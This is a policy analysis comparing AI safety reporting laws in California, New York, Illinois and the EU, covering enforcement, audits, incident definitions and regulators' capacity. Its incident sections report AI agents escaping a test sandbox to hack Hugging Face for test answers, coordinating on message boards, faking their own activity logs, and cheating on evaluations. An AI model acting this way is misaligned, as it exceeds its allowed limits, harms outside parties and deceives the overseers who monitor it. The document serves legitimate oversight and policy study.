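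A company that went a full year without registering would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The attorney general might treat a missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, which would allow a larger penalty.

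Illinois divides the work in the same way, between its attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Its penalties match New York's. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, even for repeat offenders. Private citizens cannot sue over violations in New York or Illinois. California's law doesn't expressly bar such suits, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

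The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, while California could seek at most $1 million per violation.

### Who can add to the rules

New York's law differs most from California's in the power it gives the state to make rules. Cal OES can decide little more than which federal reporting rules may replace the state's. DIGIT can adopt whatever regulations it needs to carry out the act. It may also consider new reporting or publication requirements, and the act suggests three: information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending safety frameworks to the office. DIGIT could therefore ask for much more information without new legislation.

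This power probably does not extend to safety standards. In September, Hochul said that the state might also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A rule requiring developers to build one would be hard to describe as implementing duties to publish and report, so she would most likely need a new law.

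The Illinois agency can prescribe the registration form and its contents, but it has no general rulemaking power. In both Illinois and New York, the yearly report to legislators must include any recommended changes to the law. The review that California requires covers only the law's definitions. As written, the later Illinois and New York laws therefore make it easier for officials to ask for stronger powers.

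The European Commission can change the computing threshold. If it finds the code of practice inadequate, it can set common rules for how developers carry out their duties.

### Audits in Illinois and stronger powers in Europe

Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and any other material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies.

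The auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Within 30 days, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted report and send the redacted version to the state. If officials ask for access, the developer may still redact the report. Even so, Illinois will be the only one of the three states where someone outside the company has a legal right to check the company's claims against its records.

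New York has arranged for a new research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, Infobae reported. The RAISE Act does not give the centre a right of access to developers' unreleased models.

The EU's AI Act combines information duties with powers at every higher level of oversight. Developers of models with systemic risk must test the models, assess and reduce their risks, and keep them secure. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if needed. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the act's timetable set the Commission's enforcement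 powers to begin in August 2026.

| Level of power | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Know who the companies are | No register | Statement every two years; public list of companies | Statement every year; public list of companies | Notice within two weeks; public list of models |
| 2. Receive disclosures and reports | Published framework and model reports; quarterly summaries; incidents within 15 days | As California, but incidents within 72 hours; office can add reporting duties | Incidents within 72 hours; published framework from 2028 | Documents for the AI Office; incidents without undue delay |
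| 3. Compel and check information | Ban on false statements; no audit | Ban on false statements; no audit | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Commission can demand documents and test models |
| 4. Set binding standards | Developer must follow its own framework | As California | As California, from 2028 | Duties to test models, reduce risks and secure models |
| 5. Approve, refuse or stop | None | None; filing is compulsory, but approval is not | As New York | No prior approval, but power to restrict or withdraw a model |

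### What the American bills lost

The first premise of the foothold argument is that a modest law can pass where a stronger one would fail. The negotiations over the three American laws are a fairly direct test of this, since all the negotiators had stronger proposals to consider.

In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later. Before he signed it, legislators had removed SB 53's audit and shutdown disclosure requirements and some of its employee protections, largely to meet opponents' objections.

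New York's legislature passed a much stronger RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill required developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm, give the attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol, and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It also prohibited releasing models that posed such risks, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

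Hochul asked for the changes and signed this text in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments repealed the signed version and replaced it with a text that omits the safeguards duty, the ban on release, the attorney general's access to the unredacted protocol and the duty to keep repeatable test records. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and postponed enforcement to 2027. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the move toward California's law as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

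In return, the same amendments created the DFS office and gave it rulemaking power. The law left New York with almost no control over models but with better means of collecting information than California had.

Illinois kept the audits that the other two states had dropped. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency raised concerns about the bill. Lawmakers responded by clarifying who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also ruled out private lawsuits and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, although the enacted text applies the later date only to the framework and the audits. State representative Daniel Didech said lawmakers were comfortable keeping the audits because specialist firms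 and large accounting firms could already perform them. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that it passed with broad bipartisan support.

These histories support the premise, except that the main obstacle was the governor rather than the legislature. In both California and New York, both houses passed a bill that imposed substantive duties, but the governor would not accept it. A different governor, or a legislature willing to override one, might have produced a strong law at the first attempt.

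The premise also slightly misplaces the line between what could pass and what could not. In 2025 the negotiators cut powers to *check* information as well as powers over models. They removed audits from California's bill and access to the unredacted protocol from New York's, although both are information powers at level 3. The duty to disclose passed easily, and the leading developers were already doing much of what it required voluntarily. A year later Illinois passed compulsory audits with the support of two of the companies they would cover, so the political limit can move quickly, at least by one level.

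The three laws are weaker evidence than they seem because two of them copied the first. If California's text had not been available as a compromise, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act or settled for something stronger. A better test would also count the reporting proposals that failed, such as the federal rule abandoned under Trump.

The EU is the main counterexample to the premise, since it adopted information duties and substantive powers in one law. France, Germany and Italy resisted, proposing in November 2023 to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, but they largely failed. European legislators may have found strict rules easier to accept because most of the leading developers were American. California and New York had much more of the industry to lose, so the premise fits them better than it fits governments in general.

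## Which incidents a reporting duty catches

The second premise of the foothold argument is that companies report the events that matter. It had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Agents are AI systems that work toward a goal over many steps with little supervision. California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI did report it to the European Union's AI Office. The outcomes differed partly because the two laws define an incident differently, and partly because of how officials interpreted the definitions.

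### What the definitions require

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. New York and Illinois define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. One of the four depends on the law's concept of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

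- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes. The European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches.

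| Reportable event | Must harm have occurred? | What the developer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: unauthorised access to, or change or removal of, a frontier model's weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | Whether the breach led to the injury |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes, on the scale described above | Whether the model materially contributed |
| SB 53: loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury | What counts as loss of control, which the law does not define |
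| SB 53: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No | Whether the model used deception, whether a test was designed to elicit it, and whether it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | Yes | How serious the harm is |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | Whether the disruption is serious and irreversible |
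| EU: breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | A breach of the law is enough | Whether someone has broken the law |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | How serious the harm is |
| EU, on the Commission's reading: serious cybersecurity breach | The breach is enough | How serious the breach is |

SB 53's harm requirements have some odd results. If foreign spies copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category. Yet the state would hardly need a report to learn about a disaster that killed 51 people. Arnold and Llerena object that governments would learn little new from reports limited to massive harm.

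Only the deception category could give the state an early warning. But to apply it, the developer must first settle difficult questions, and Arnold and Llerena note that a company often can't answer them without more information, which incident reporting is supposed to produce.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026, Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)) explains that legislators wrote the EU definition for AI systems with a specific purpose. They didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so damage to data or software may not count. SB 53 expressly includes intangible property but counts property damage only above $1 billion (text in AGORA's archive).

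### Three incidents between May and July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from doing so. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some reached the internet, apparently worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. "The models were told to hack," as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* put it, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

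The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), which quotes Politico's account. Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, and a more capable internal model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

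The RubyGems incident happened earlier, in May, but became public later, when independent security researchers revealed it in September. RubyGems is an online registry where programmers share packages of code written in the language Ruby. According to Herbosch, OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

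The Australian Medicare breach followed in June and involved a government health portal. It also became known after the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch treats it and RubyGems as a sign that companies may be reporting too little.

The table applies each test to the three events. Some answers are conditional because they depend on facts OpenAI would know better than outsiders.

| Test | Hugging Face, July | RubyGems, May | Australian Medicare, June |
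|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: weights breach causing death or injury | No, nobody was injured | No known injury | Only if the breach involved a model's weights and someone was injured |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No, far below the required scale | No known harm on that scale | Only if the harm reached that scale |
| SB 53: loss of control causing death or injury | No, nobody was injured | No known injury | Only if someone was injured |
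| SB 53: deception showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable; the increase in risk is the hardest part | Unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI | Unclear whether a model deceived OpenAI |
| EU Act: serious harm of the four listed kinds | Probably not, because the damage was not physical | Probably not, for the same reason | Only if it seriously harmed health or broke EU rights law, for example |
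| Commission's reading: serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, on a reading that includes attacks by a model | Arguable, since OpenAI disputes the facts | Probably, if the breach was serious enough |
| EU Act: a model within the Act's scope | Probably, through GPT-5.6 Sol | Depends on the models involved | Depends on the models involved |
| What happened | OpenAI reported it to the EU; California said it was below the threshold | No formal report to the EU by 18 September | OpenAI has not said whether it reported it to the EU |

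### Below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, who heads the homeland security division at Cal OES, testified about the Hugging Face attack at a legislative hearing on 10 August. He said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He also said that what the state knew came from voluntary public disclosure, not from a legal duty. He did not explain which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

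The incident clearly caused no death, injury or billion-dollar damage, so only the deception category could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena had found every element of that category uncertain. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information, but the public did not then know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after the hearing, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had done so by faking parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception considerably easier to argue than it was when Snow testified.

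The law also excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to cover the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the words better because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Elicited behaviour can be hard to separate from an incident, though. KQED describes an earlier case in which a researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's model Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did so, then went beyond the request by building itself a route to the wider internet. A developer could reasonably call the first step elicited behaviour and the second an incident.

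The hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered the attack too remote from mass casualties or damage on that scale. One could answer that catastrophic risk under SB 53 includes models that evade control and carry out cyberattacks without human oversight, and these agents did both. The attack did not reach catastrophic scale, but a category meant to provide warnings can hardly require that. Careful lawyers could disagree, and under SB 53 the developer makes the first decision.

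Officials seem to have reached their answer early. OpenAI's witness at the hearing said he could not yet give a definite legal classification because the company was still investigating. The background paper for legislators described reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only category that might have covered the attack.

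Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general principle, since the state's emergency services don't need to know about a stolen laptop at OpenAI. But Snow had described the summer's incidents as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising the live systems of uninvolved parties. If a reporting law for frontier AI doesn't cover such incidents, the government will miss much of what it would want to know.

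Even if an attack had been reportable, the report would have given the state only limited facts. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that California would probably learn more from voluntary disclosure than from SB 53.

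### The report to Brussels

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public learned of them (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). OpenAI's disclosure included a report to the AI Office on Hugging Face. Read literally, the AI Act might not have required that report, because nothing on the public record clearly fits any of the four outcomes.

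The Commission's guidelines fill part of this gap. They count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, with cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of the developer's systems as examples. This wording could cover only attacks on a model, but Herbosch infers that the model can be the attacker too, because the guidelines also mention self-exfiltration, in which a model copies out its own weights. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports this inference because it requires signatories to report any serious cybersecurity breach that their model directly or indirectly led to.

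Neither text is binding law, and a court could reject the Commission's interpretation. Companies still have good reason to follow that interpretation, because the Commission alone enforces these rules and has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code.

The other difficulty is that the Act may not have covered the models at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads it as exempting tests done before a model reaches the market, and ties the reporting duty to market access. The Next Web reported that lawyers have made a similar objection to the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, describes the AI Office's requests for information in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If this reading is right, the most capable models could be outside the duty during the months when developers test them with the fewest safeguards.

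Herbosch answers that a model need only contribute indirectly to an incident. GPT-5.6 Sol took part and was already public when the agents compromised Hugging Face, so its involvement could trigger the duty. Once it did, OpenAI's report had to cover the internal model too, since a report that left out the main attacker would be of little use. The code helps his case a little because its reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, not only after release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But Herbosch accepts that the internal model could not have triggered the duty alone. OpenAI released Sol on the day the agents began their four days of hacking. If it had released Sol a week later, the case for a compulsory report would have been much weaker.

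OpenAI's report is therefore only modest evidence that the EU's duty works. It shows that a report can result when officials interpret the duty broadly and the company has signed the code and is willing to report. In the RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

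News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported a fourth incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed a report but would not give its date. Both could be true if OpenAI filed after Euractiv's article, but a report filed only after press coverage would do little to satisfy a duty to report "without undue delay".

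### What the known cases leave out

Hugging Face announced its own breach, independent researchers exposed the RubyGems incident, and Reuters connected OpenAI to the German wiki. None of these events became public because of an American reporting duty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered such incidents. OpenAI has announced a voluntary framework for disclosing them, but Johnston wanted a legal duty that applies whichever company the next incident comes from.

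This counts against the second premise, though the public cases are not a fair sample. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so Cal OES may have received some that are not public. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had arrived through the state's reporting portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not give a number.

Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. In about 141,000 test logs, it found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, because a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that doesn't search its logs may never have anything to report.

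### A wider definition

LawAI has recommended changing SB 53 so that observable events, rather than harm, trigger the duty to report. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, if the harm fell within the law's categories of catastrophic risk or came about through automated AI research. The proposal would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot benefit from failing to look for them.

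The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify under this list, without any debate about what the agents intended. The Medicare breach would probably qualify if a model carried it out autonomously. RubyGems is less certain because the parties disagree about what the agents did. But a company can examine a package to establish whether it tried to steal credentials, which is much easier than deciding whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

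A second addition is near misses, which LawAI would have developers report along with anything else they consider material to public safety, public health or national security. The events of 2026 are a good argument for this. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, and Snow said that similar behaviour had appeared in the weeks before the attack. A report in May could have given California about two months' warning before the agents reached Hugging Face, though it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on it.

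The third change would attach the duty to the developer instead of the model. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve a frontier model, and encourages developers to report others. Public information does not show whether the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack exceeded the law's computing threshold. Anthropic's witness told the hearing that one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model. Under LawAI's proposal, a frontier developer would report qualifying incidents that involve any of its foundation models, including those still in training.

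LawAI also wants to let Cal OES add categories by regulation. Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, California got a law passed partly by settling for one that would miss such an attack.

### Too many reports, or unclear ones

Bommasani and colleagues worry that a broad definition buries the important reports, which is a greater risk for some kinds of events than others. Judging by Anthropic's three cases, autonomous attacks on outsiders still seem rare. Circumvention of controls could be far more common. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If every minor evasion counted, a large developer might have thousands to report. Nobody has said whether an attack involving 700 agents counts as one incident or 700.

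OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the attack on Hugging Face as an AI incident because a malfunction led to a compromise of another company's infrastructure. The summary is AI-generated and not an official view. The OECD's monitor is a public catalogue that places no duty on anyone, so it can include almost everything, but a law has to be more selective.

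Still, the volume looks manageable if the first report stays short. If a wider duty brought Cal OES 500 notices a year and an official spent an hour on each, reading them would take about a quarter of one person's working year. The larger burdens would be detailed follow-up and engineers writing reports when they should be containing an attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a simple notice first and a fuller account once the incident is over, and put less urgent events in periodic reports. They would reserve heavier requirements for narrower categories of incident. This seems better than a high reporting threshold because it limits the work per report without leaving incidents unreported.

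Unclear duties are harder to fix by adding categories. A cautious company will report doubtful cases, while a company that prefers silence will find a reading that permits it, so officials may learn most about the cautious companies, which concern them least. LawAI's list of observable events reduces this problem. Its catch-all for whatever a developer considers material helps little, because a company can comply by considering nothing material, and the state would have trouble proving otherwise. The catch-all does little harm as a supplement to a firm list, but it could not replace one.

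Herbosch's advice for Europe raises the same difficulty. He would have developers report a near miss when it indicates a material increase in systemic risk, which requires a judgement close to the one that makes SB 53's deception category so uncertain. He also proposes encouraging reports, possibly with a safe harbour like aviation's, which protects people from sanctions if they report. In a softer version, the AI Office would treat a company as acting in good faith if it reports all its incidents. That would encourage reports in doubtful cases, although full protection could also let a careless company escape a penalty by filing promptly.

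None of these proposals would cover every dangerous model. LawAI's version still applies only to frontier developers, although LawAI expects that more efficient training will produce models that surpass today's frontier while using less computing power than the threshold. A company that built only such models would not have to report even an autonomous cyberattack.

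## How reports become knowledge a regulator can use

Even under a well-drafted reporting duty, each report is only one company's account of one event. Suppose a developer tells California that a model evaded its monitoring software for six hours before an engineer noticed. The official who reads this doesn't know whether the account is complete, whether other companies' models do the same, or whether it happened once in a thousand runs or once in a hundred million. To find out, the official needs a way to check the account, reports similar enough to compare across companies, and a measure of how much the models were used, which statisticians call exposure. The agency also needs staff who understand the technology and a way to ask follow-up questions.

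The third premise of the foothold argument is that a public body will do this work. American AI reporting laws are too new to provide much evidence for or against this premise, but transport agencies have collected safety reports for decades, with very uneven results.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but no system carried the warning to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took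 over handling the reports, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who sees something unsafe can send NASA a report. Analysts with aviation experience check it for urgent hazards and may telephone the reporter to fill in gaps. They remove the reporter's name and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, though NASA can't order any of them to act.

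The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will normally waive the penalty if the pilot filed a report within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years.

In recent years the arrangement has attracted roughly 100,000 reports a year, far more than enforcement could have obtained. The reports are good for discovering hazards, but NASA warns that they cannot show how often a hazard occurs, because people choose whether to file. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that the airport has become more dangerous, or that pilots there have started worrying about penalties.

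Like NASA, Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives California's reports, doesn't impose penalties itself. But it may pass a report on to other state agencies, presumably including the attorney general's office, and SB 53 does not require it to remove the company's name first. The promise of leniency would also matter less to AI developers than it does to pilots. Pilots value the waiver because the FAA can ground them, whereas a large AI developer probably fears lawsuits and bad publicity more than a state penalty of at most $1 million. And two pilots and a controller may each describe the same near collision, while the developer is often the only party that can describe what its model did.

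### General Motors' ignition switches

The TREAD Act of 2000 created a system closer to SB 53's, in which companies have to report to a government agency. Congress passed it after failures of Firestone tyres, mostly on Ford Explorers, had killed more than 200 people. Under the act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires carmakers to file early-warning reports every quarter. The reports list claims involving deaths and injuries, and give counts of complaints, warranty claims and other signs of trouble by vehicle part. NHTSA was supposed to use the data to spot defects before they killed many people.

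It missed one of the worst defects of the period. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors cars, the ignition switch could slip out of position while someone was driving, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general explained in a 2015 audit how NHTSA had overlooked the problem. A car may contain some 15,000 components, but the early-warning rules sorted reports into 24 broad categories. None was specific to ignition switches, so companies could classify similar failures differently. NHTSA did little to verify that the reports were accurate or complete, and its analysts did not follow standard statistical practice when looking for trends. One employee did the first screening of consumers' complaints, which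 averaged about 330 a day, leaving less than a minute and a half for each even if the screening took up a full eight-hour day.

NHTSA could follow up on a report by asking for the underlying documents. It did so for a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin, which GM had coded as involving none of the listed components. The documents included a state trooper's report that linked the switch to the failure of the airbags. Staff read the trooper's report but did not pursue the discrepancy. They had also misunderstood how the airbags depended on the switch. Officials considered a formal investigation in 2007 but decided against it, partly because the Cobalt did not stand out from similar cars in their data.

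GM deserves much of the blame, since some of its engineers had known about problems with the switch for about a decade. A lawsuit over a woman's death in Georgia finally exposed the defect. An engineer working for her family compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. The case is a serious counterexample to the third premise, even though an audit of a notorious failure will naturally find faults and NHTSA has used early-warning data in other investigations. Besides receiving reports, NHTSA could demand documents and order a recall, and it still didn't connect the evidence in its files.

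SB 53 asks for a short description of an event and the reasons it qualifies, instead of using fixed categories. Developers can therefore describe failures that nobody anticipated, but their reports are harder to compare because two companies may use different words for the same behaviour. A form with both fixed categories and space for a free description would probably work better than either alone.

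### Crashes without miles

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or the more limited systems that assist a human driver. Companies generally had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The agency could start without a new act of Congress because it already had the necessary powers and a large regulatory apparatus.

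The first results, in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, about 70%. NHTSA warned readers not to rank companies by these counts, because the order did not require companies to report the number of miles driven with each system. Tesla had far more such cars on the road than most of its rivals. Better monitoring can also make a company look more dangerous. Tesla's cars transmitted data to the company automatically, so it learned of crashes that another manufacturer might never have heard about.

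Incident counts are hard to compare without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. If one company reports 300 crashes over 100 million miles and another reports 30 over 5 million, the first has ten times as many crashes but half the crash rate, 3 per million miles instead of 6. Because Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, chose to publish its mileage, its researchers and others have been able to calculate its crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers.

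Reports without a measure of exposure can still reveal a particular danger. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had already hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. Regulators discovered the omission because they could compare a video of the crash with what Cruise had told them.

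NHTSA later changed the order so that, from June 2025, companies had five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer had to report many less serious crashes of cars with driver assistance. A drop in reports after that date might reflect the new rules rather than safer cars. California will have the same difficulty if it widens its definition of an incident, since a rise in reports could then be a sign that the law is working better.

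Anthropic's search of its test logs found roughly one case of unauthorised access for every 47,000 logs, a rare example of an AI incident count with a measure of exposure. A regulator could compare this rate with a rival's only if both companies had run similar tests and counted cases in the same way. SB 53 does not require incident reports to include the number of runs, users or hours of operation.

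### What Cal OES and DFS can find out

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a frontier developer but specifies little about what happens next. An official can telephone the company with questions, but, as LawAI points out, nothing in the law authorises Cal OES to require a follow-up report or a technical investigation. The quarterly summaries about models used inside a company have a similar weakness. They cover only the assessments the developer chose to make, so a developer that assesses its internal risks less thoroughly will have less to disclose.

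Reports are also difficult to check. The state can penalise a large developer for a materially false statement, but late amendments exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The exemption is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake early in an investigation, but it means that an official who suspects a report is misleading has to find out what the company knew when it wrote it, without any special power to demand its records.

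California cannot be sure which companies ought to be reporting. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, although other companies may well have passed the threshold without disclosing how much computation they used. Without a register, the state cannot tell whether a company that files no reports had no incidents, failed to report them, or was not covered by the law.

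The governor's budget for 2026–27 includes about $3 billion and 1,914 positions for Cal OES, according to the California Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 5. Those figures cover everything from earthquakes to grants for crime victims, and don't show how many people work on AI. The reporting portal belongs to the office's cybersecurity centre, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows. That seems a sensible place for reports about hacking, but less obviously so for reports about a model that deceives its developer or helps with a biological weapon. At least one AI policy researcher, who co-wrote the November report by Ziosi and her colleagues, has since joined Cal OES.

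The cost estimate published for SB 53 was mostly for an agency that does not receive the reports under the final law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to need eight positions and $2 million a year to review reports, investigate and enforce the law, and that it could not do this without additional money. The estimate seems to date from an earlier version of the bill, which had developers report to the attorney general. The final version sent the reports to Cal OES instead, but the analysis listed no cost for that office. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that shaped the law, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies' resources.

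New York has made better provision for this work. DFS already supervises banks and insurers, and since 2017 it has required them to report certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it has experience with confidential files and reluctant companies. The RAISE Act does not give it the same powers of examination over AI developers, but it does give DFS a dedicated budget and the ability to add reporting rules. The two agencies start from these positions:

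| What an agency needs | Cal OES under SB 53 | DFS under the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A list of who should report | None | Compulsory register of large developers |
| A way to ask again | Informal questions; amended reports are optional | Named contacts; can consider rules requiring more information after an incident |
| A means of checking | Referral to the attorney general; no right to inspect | Referral to the attorney general; help from a university centre without a right of access to models |
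| A measure of exposure | Not required | Not required, but the office might add it by rule |
| Staff and money | Cybersecurity centre; no separate AI budget in the 2025 estimate | $10.4 million for implementation; first full-time hire by September 2026 |

DFS therefore has a better chance of making the third premise true, but its advantage is mostly potential because it has not yet had to judge a compulsory incident report. More money also would not have helped NHTSA much if its staff had kept misreading the evidence.

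### Who else learns of an incident

United's warning in 1974 didn't reach the people who needed it, and SB 53 could allow the same thing to happen. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They must first give serious weight to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. LawAI notes that the law does not let them send a report to other developers exposed to the same failure, and only arguably lets them send it to other states. The law doesn't authorise them to share the summaries about internal use at all. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use.

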